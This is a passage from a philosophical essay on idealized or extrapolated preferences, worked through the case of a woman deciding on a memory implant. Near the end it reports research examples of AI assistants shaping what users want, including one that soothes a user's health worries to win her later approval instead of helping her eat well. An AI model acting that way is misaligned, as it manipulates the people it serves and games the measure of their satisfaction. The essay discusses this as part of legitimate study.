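If the disagreement survives every correction of this kind, and nothing about Mara favours one order over the other, her preference is more likely to be indeterminate. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two hotels will choose whichever one cuts its price by a pound. If the implant's benefit rises from 7 to 7.5, the complete routes still disagree, because their final worries are 8 and 6. Even if this question has no determinate answer, many others do, just as some people really are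 bald although, as Carlsmith points out, nobody can say exactly who qualifies.

The case that a person has no further preference rests on evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though both described the same odds. In others, people came to like an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for their preferences affects how those preferences form. If a single question can do this, fifty imagined years of reading, remembering and calming down might create a preference rather than uncover one.

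The evidence doesn't show that Mara wants only what she now says she wants. Fred asked for box A, but he already wanted the diamond before anyone questioned him. A more plausible version of the claim counts only a person's present requests and present aims. The research also casts doubt on the present preference, since an answer that changes with the wording of a question is hardly settled. The friend could ask Mara on several days and in several ways. If she always refuses, her present preference is at least stable.

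In the example, Mara's preference seems best described as indeterminate, because neither complete route contains a mistake and nothing in her situation favours either order. A critic could reply that her preference is definite, since she refuses now, and that only someone who already thinks the imagined Maras' choices determine what she prefers has reason to call it indeterminate. With a real person, the friend could also never be sure that he had found every mistake, and he needs a way to act while these questions remain open.

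### Keeping only what every route shares

One cautious approach is to act only on preferences that every route leads to. In Arbital's version of extrapolated volition, an AI would similarly act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated selves predictably want the same thing. For example, nearly all of them might want not to become paperclips but disagree about the best pizza topping.

Mara's five routes lead to different answers about the implant. They would all lead to accepting it if the benefit were above 12, the highest final worry on any route, and they would all lead to refusing it if the benefit were below 4, the lowest. With a benefit of 7, the routes split, so the friend gets no verdict.

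He may do better with narrower questions. Suppose the clinic develops a version with an off switch, which halves the final worry on every route. The highest worry is then 6, and all five Maras accept. All five, including the two who think Mara should have the operation, might also agree that nobody should operate on her without her consent.

They could also agree to keep the choice open. If the clinic will hold a free place for Mara for five years, she can refuse today and still accept later. But the friend shouldn't assume that every version of Mara would want this. The Mara with only the recall upgrade has a worry of 12, and she might ask the clinic to remove her name in case she weakens.

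Requiring agreement also gives a special role to the outcome of doing nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose preferences an AI assistant should serve if its actions can change what a person wants. They compare eight rules and find flaws in all of them. One rule allows the assistant to act only if every self the person could become would find the result at least as good as doing nothing.

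In one example, Bob doesn't want the assistant to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see them all the time. Doing nothing is the only policy acceptable to both the current Bob and the Bob he would become. It always passes this test, because a policy only has to be no worse than doing nothing.

For Mara, doing nothing means living without the implant. If she already had one and the friend asked whether a surgeon should remove it, the same disagreement would mean leaving it in place. The rule would lead to opposite outcomes in the two cases, even though the imagined Maras valued the two lives the same way in both. Following the rule is a reasonable way to avoid acting against any of the Maras, but it doesn't reveal what Mara prefers.

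Carroll and colleagues also notice that the same numbers can fit a different story. Suppose the first Bob hates exercise and the later Bob loves it. Many people would now side with the later Bob, although the numbers are unchanged. Likewise, the same figures could describe a Mara who comes to accept the implant because she has made peace with her losses or because a salesman has worn her down. The friend has to look at what happened along the route as well as the final verdict.

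### Adding up the selves

The friend could combine the verdicts instead of waiting for the Maras to agree. *Aggregating moral preferences* (Adler, 2016) describes a similar problem for theories on which moral facts depend on the preferences of a community of idealized advisers. If the advisers still rank the options differently, someone has to say how to combine their rankings.

A simple vote among the five Maras favours refusal by three to two. But the friend might object that three of the routes are unfinished or never started, and that a Mara with recall alone is only a stage on the way to a Mara with both upgrades. If he counts only the complete routes, the vote is one to one. If he leaves out only the Mara with no upgrade, because he wanted to look beyond her refusal, it is two to two.

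Counting strength of preference as well doesn't solve this, because the result depends on whether the friend includes the incomplete routes. All five figures in the table add up to −3, which favours refusal, while the two complete routes add up to zero. He could include the incomplete routes because those Maras are closer to the real one and she could understand them more easily, or leave them out because each lacks an improvement he thought relevant.

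Pettigrew offers a more developed way to combine a person's selves. He is interested in ordinary people whose values change over time. Cheragh, for instance, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so that she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish that she had. Consulting only her future self would leave her dissatisfied with either choice. Pettigrew proposes averaging the values of her past, present and future selves, with some counting for more than others:

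*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the values the different selves give to an outcome, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the selves' weights, which add up to 1, and *U* is the combined value. If Cheragh isn't sure how things will turn out, she works out *U* for each possible outcome and averages the results, weighting each by how likely that outcome is.

Beliefs don't need this treatment. Suppose someone half hears a weather forecast and thinks the forecaster was equally likely to have given a 90% or a 30% chance of rain. She should now put the chance at 60%. Similarly, if she knows she will learn more and respond to it rationally, her present beliefs should already be an average of the beliefs she might come to hold, weighted by how likely each is. No comparable rule applies to values. This helps explain why the friend can give Mara the surgical facts without balancing one Mara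 against another, but can't do the same with calm or old memories.

If the friend applies the formula to the two complete Maras with equal weights, the combined value of accepting is zero. If he also gives the present Mara a weight of *w* and divides the rest equally between the other two, the total is −*w*, so any positive weight on her present view breaks the tie in favor of refusing.

However, Pettigrew's selves have lived or may live the person's life. The older Erik would have to sit on the rides, which is a good reason to consider what he would enjoy. Mara won't become most of the imagined Maras, whatever she decides about the implant. They have no lives that her choice could improve or spoil, so the friend can't defend their share of the vote as fairness to them. He has to argue that they understand her interests or represent her values, and their disagreement makes that harder to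 believe.

The figures must also be on the same scale. Scales of value, like temperature scales, differ only in their unit and zero point, but averaging a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one still gives a meaningless number. If the Mara who accepts after both upgrades feels everything twice as strongly as the Mara who refuses, her +1 should perhaps count as +2, which would turn the tie into an acceptance. We couldn't tell whether their units match from hearing one Mara call the implant slightly better than no implant and the other call it slightly worse.

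The result can also depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. When the options are described simply, adopting her has a combined value of 2 and not adopting her has a value of 1. He then distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one and supposes that her parent's values will change as her character becomes clear. With equal weights for the present self and two later ones, the value of adopting her falls to 0, and the recommendation reverses. Pettigrew responds by describing the possibilities in so much detail that adding more would not change how much the person values them.

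Mara's friend can produce the same effect by dividing a route. The route with recall first and regulation second might start with her childhood memories or with her adult ones. If he counts these as two routes and both lead her to accept, the vote among all the Maras becomes three to three. If he divides the route into three, acceptance wins. Pettigrew's reply is less useful here, because there may always be another book or conversation that would send Mara in a new direction.

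In a parliament of selves, the selves would bargain as well as vote. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky says that such a parliament is appealing because it offers a workable procedure for turning one person's several volitions into a single answer, not because it sounds like the ultimate truth about value. Another reader asks why voting should settle comparisons within one person when people don't accept it as a final way to settle comparisons between different people.

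The objection is fair if the parliament is meant to reveal Mara's real preference, but it matters less if the friend only wants help deciding what to do next. A Mara who wants the implant and a Mara who dreads it might settle on a six-month trial with an off switch, which neither had proposed. The friend could then suggest it to the real Mara, who might like it for her own reasons.

### Giving more weight to a no

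Yudkowsky suggests that spread, muddle and distance should weaken a distant self's instructions ("do this") faster than its warnings ("don't do that"). He imagines an 80% chance that our far-future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

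His explanation is that a warning usually rules out only a few possible futures, whereas an instruction rules out nearly all but one. Mistakenly avoiding one future therefore still leaves a person many good ones, while mistakenly steering towards one may leave them no alternative.

Yudkowsky gives no formula, so the numbers here are invented to show how the rule could work. Suppose each imagined upgrade halves the strength of a yes and reduces the strength of a no by a tenth. After two upgrades, a yes keeps 25% of its strength and a no keeps 81%. The tie between the two complete Maras then becomes a clear refusal. To win, a yes would have to start more than three times as strong as the no.

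Before the friend applies this rule, he has to decide what counts as a no. One version of Mara might warn him, "Don't have the implant", but a version who accepts it could warn him, "Don't let her miss this". Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with tiny flowing machines that compute something he can't understand. Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. The giant mind tells him that creating the puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, which sounds like a warning, but he can heed it only by building the machines.

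So the friend should judge an answer by how many possibilities it leaves open, not by whether it is phrased as a yes or a no. If surgeons can never remove the implant but Mara can always have it later, refusing now leaves more open, so Yudkowsky's rule favours the refusing Maras. If the clinic is about to close for good and the implant has an off switch, accepting may leave more open, and the rule could favour the accepting Maras.

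An imagined Mara can think the implant would be good for the real Mara and still object to anyone forcing or tricking her into having it. If every imagined Mara objects, they agree firmly that the friend may not override the real Mara, but that doesn't settle whether she should choose the implant.

Yudkowsky advises leaving options open where extrapolations don't converge. In his proposal for humanity, an AI that finds people's wishes too chaotic to predict should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Following the same approach, the friend would tell Mara what he found and avoid doing anything that makes the choice for her. Blackford's advice to take small steps also helps keep options open.

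Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky became less sure of the rules about yes and no. He worried that they would make it too hard to replace a bad starting point with a better one, and he moved them from the core of his proposal to a list of possible additions. The same worry applies to Mara, because someone who always gives extra weight to refusals will tend to leave people as they are, including those who would be glad of a change. The rule is a sensible precaution when a mistake would be permanent, but it gives the friend no reason to think that the refusing Maras know her better than the accepting ones do.

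### Letting the refusal stand

The friend could also stop consulting imagined people and accept what Mara says. She still refuses after hearing the surgical figures and his arguments, and for Yudkowsky an informed refusal like this settles the matter between friends.

Yudkowsky's reasons are mainly about the failings of helpers. For example, he thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. These reasons apply whether Mara's real preference is unknown, indeterminate or the same as her refusal, so the friend can use them to decide how to treat her but not to work out which of these is true. Yudkowsky also recognizes exceptions, such as parents and children, and he doesn't extend the rule to a genie. He thinks a person who gave Fred a genie would share the blame if it warned him that his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway. Mara's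 case is much easier because her refusal endangers nobody.

If the friend also claims that Mara's present refusal is her real preference, that claim is open to the same doubt as the imagined verdicts. Those looked doubtful because they depended on which upgrade happened to come first, and her refusal also depends on the order of events in her life. She met certain people, read certain books and had certain quarrels in an order that nobody chose, let alone chose for its wisdom. If she had lost a grandmother before a friendship ended, instead of afterwards, she might think differently about forgetting.

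The objection shows that Mara's present refusal is no less accidental in origin than the other verdicts, but not that they all deserve equal weight. The present Mara is the one who will have the operation or go without it. She can also reply for herself, whereas her friend has to make up all of an imagined Mara's replies.

Following someone's present wishes can still go badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He becomes one only after his AI assistant motivates him to, and then he hates it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him, however miserable he became. Serving only a person's original preferences can also entrench them. If Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, such an assistant would keep him one and draw him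 back if he began to lose interest.

These are reasons to keep asking a person rather than to overrule their answer. Derek's assistant goes wrong because it never consults the later Derek. If Mara refuses today and her friend asks again next year, she can change her mind without being pushed. If the offer expires tomorrow, she won't have that chance, and someone has to rely on her present view or override it. Overriding it would be hard to defend, given how little her friend knows about the other versions of Mara.

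### Advisers instead of judges

Carlsmith ends up keeping the imagined selves but denying them authority. In his view, what a person would want under some ideal conditions is just another fact, and she has to choose how to respond to it. He mentions a friend who was upset by the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The friend seemed to think he would then have to adopt Voldemort's values. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, along with whatever in him had led to it, even if every ideal procedure produced the same result.

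Mara could treat her extrapolated selves the same way. The one who recovered her memories before calming down might tell her, "You think the old losses would stay unbearable, but I have faced them and they don't." The one who was calm first might say, "I felt fine until the memories came back, and then I had to grieve again." Mara can consider both remarks without counting how many selves favor the implant. She may realize that her decision depends on whether anyone would help her deal with the memories once they returned. The clinic can answer that question, though it was not part of any of the five verdicts.

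She doesn't have to trust every adviser equally. Carlsmith describes a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and watch how things would have turned out, but is not much smarter than he is. He trusts it a great deal, partly because it is ordinary. He then imagines letting it copy itself, modify its mind and build a civilization. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to what it learned. As the ghosts became stranger, his confidence would fade, and deciding whether to follow them would eventually be more like creating a value than discovering one.

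If no self sets the standard, Mara can still make ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging the surgical risk or overlooking something she cares about. But on this view, if she avoids such mistakes, her decision can't turn out to be wrong because some imagined Mara disagrees. Her choice may then seem arbitrary, as if she might as well toss a coin. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete reply to this, but he notes that people aren't indifferent to choices like these, and Mara would mind very much if a coin toss decided this one.

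Yudkowsky comes close to this position when someone asks what to do if they disagree with humanity's extrapolated volition. He calls it foolish for people to argue with their own extrapolated volition, because they would be resisting a good answer they would otherwise have reached. But he also says that humanity's extrapolated volition has "no moral authority", and that he needs to make his own decisions to grow up. He worries that people who relied on their volitions for answers might one day hear that asking their volitions was the only method they knew.

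When Mara's routes lead to different answers, she has less reason to worry about resisting a good one, because whatever she decides will match one of them. Treating the selves as advisers seems the best of these approaches for a close decision like hers. It uses what the friend learned by imagining them, and it doesn't require him to pretend that they agree. It would not satisfy someone who wanted a theory of value to settle what is good for Mara regardless of what she decides. It also doesn't help with people who can't decide for themselves, such as young children, because someone else has to choose which adviser to follow.

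### How choosing the route can choose the answer

An adviser can still mislead, and so can the person who chooses the advisers. Suppose the friend, who wants Mara to accept the operation, imagines her with her memories restored and then calmed, and tells her that a wiser Mara would have it. Someone who wanted her to refuse could imagine the calm first and the memories second, and tell her that a wiser Mara would stay as she is. Both would be telling the truth about the Mara they imagined, and each could describe his route as a complete set of improvements in a sensible order.

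He might do this without meaning to. If he picks one of the five routes at random, he has a 40% chance of getting an acceptance. If he dislikes a refusal and tries another route, his chance of getting at least one acceptance rises to 70%, and with a third try to 90%. He could easily find a flaw in each route he abandoned, since every route has some flaw.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of selection gerrymandering. He thinks the programmers of his proposed AI might fairly have three tries at choosing whose wishes to extrapolate and how, if the earlier ones fail. He equates this with 1.6 bits of influence over the future. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. Mara's friend is asking only one such question, so the influence Yudkowsky would allow over humanity's whole future is more than enough to choose Mara's answer for her.

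The danger grows when the person choosing the route can also change the real Mara. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. Its developers trained it to maximize her later satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but content, and would tell the developers that the assistant had helped if they asked. Similarly, a clinic that offered free counselling before every consultation could calm its clients into accepting the implant, then cite their approval as evidence that they had wanted it all along.

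Reporting several routes would solve part of the problem. The friend could list the routes he will consider before he works out where any of them lead, then tell Mara about all of them, including any he later rejected. He could add that the two complete routes lead to different answers, depending on whether she faces her old losses before or after she becomes calmer. Mara would then know that "a wiser you would accept" is true only of some wiser Maras. She could also challenge his reasons for rejecting a route.

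But someone has to write the list of routes, and a friend who loves gadgets may not think of one on which Mara spends ten years with people who live happily without gadgets. A longer list also wouldn't remove a bias that all the routes share. For example, if he always imagines old memories as painful, he will underestimate how often recall would lead her to accept.

The report may also influence Mara. Since the order of two dilemmas could sway even professional philosophers, she might be swayed by which of her imagined selves she hears about first. If Kanwal and Tran are right that asking about a preference helps to form it, careful wording can't completely prevent this. But he can present the routes in a different order on another day, ask someone who hopes for the opposite answer to check his list, and invite Mara to add her own routes.
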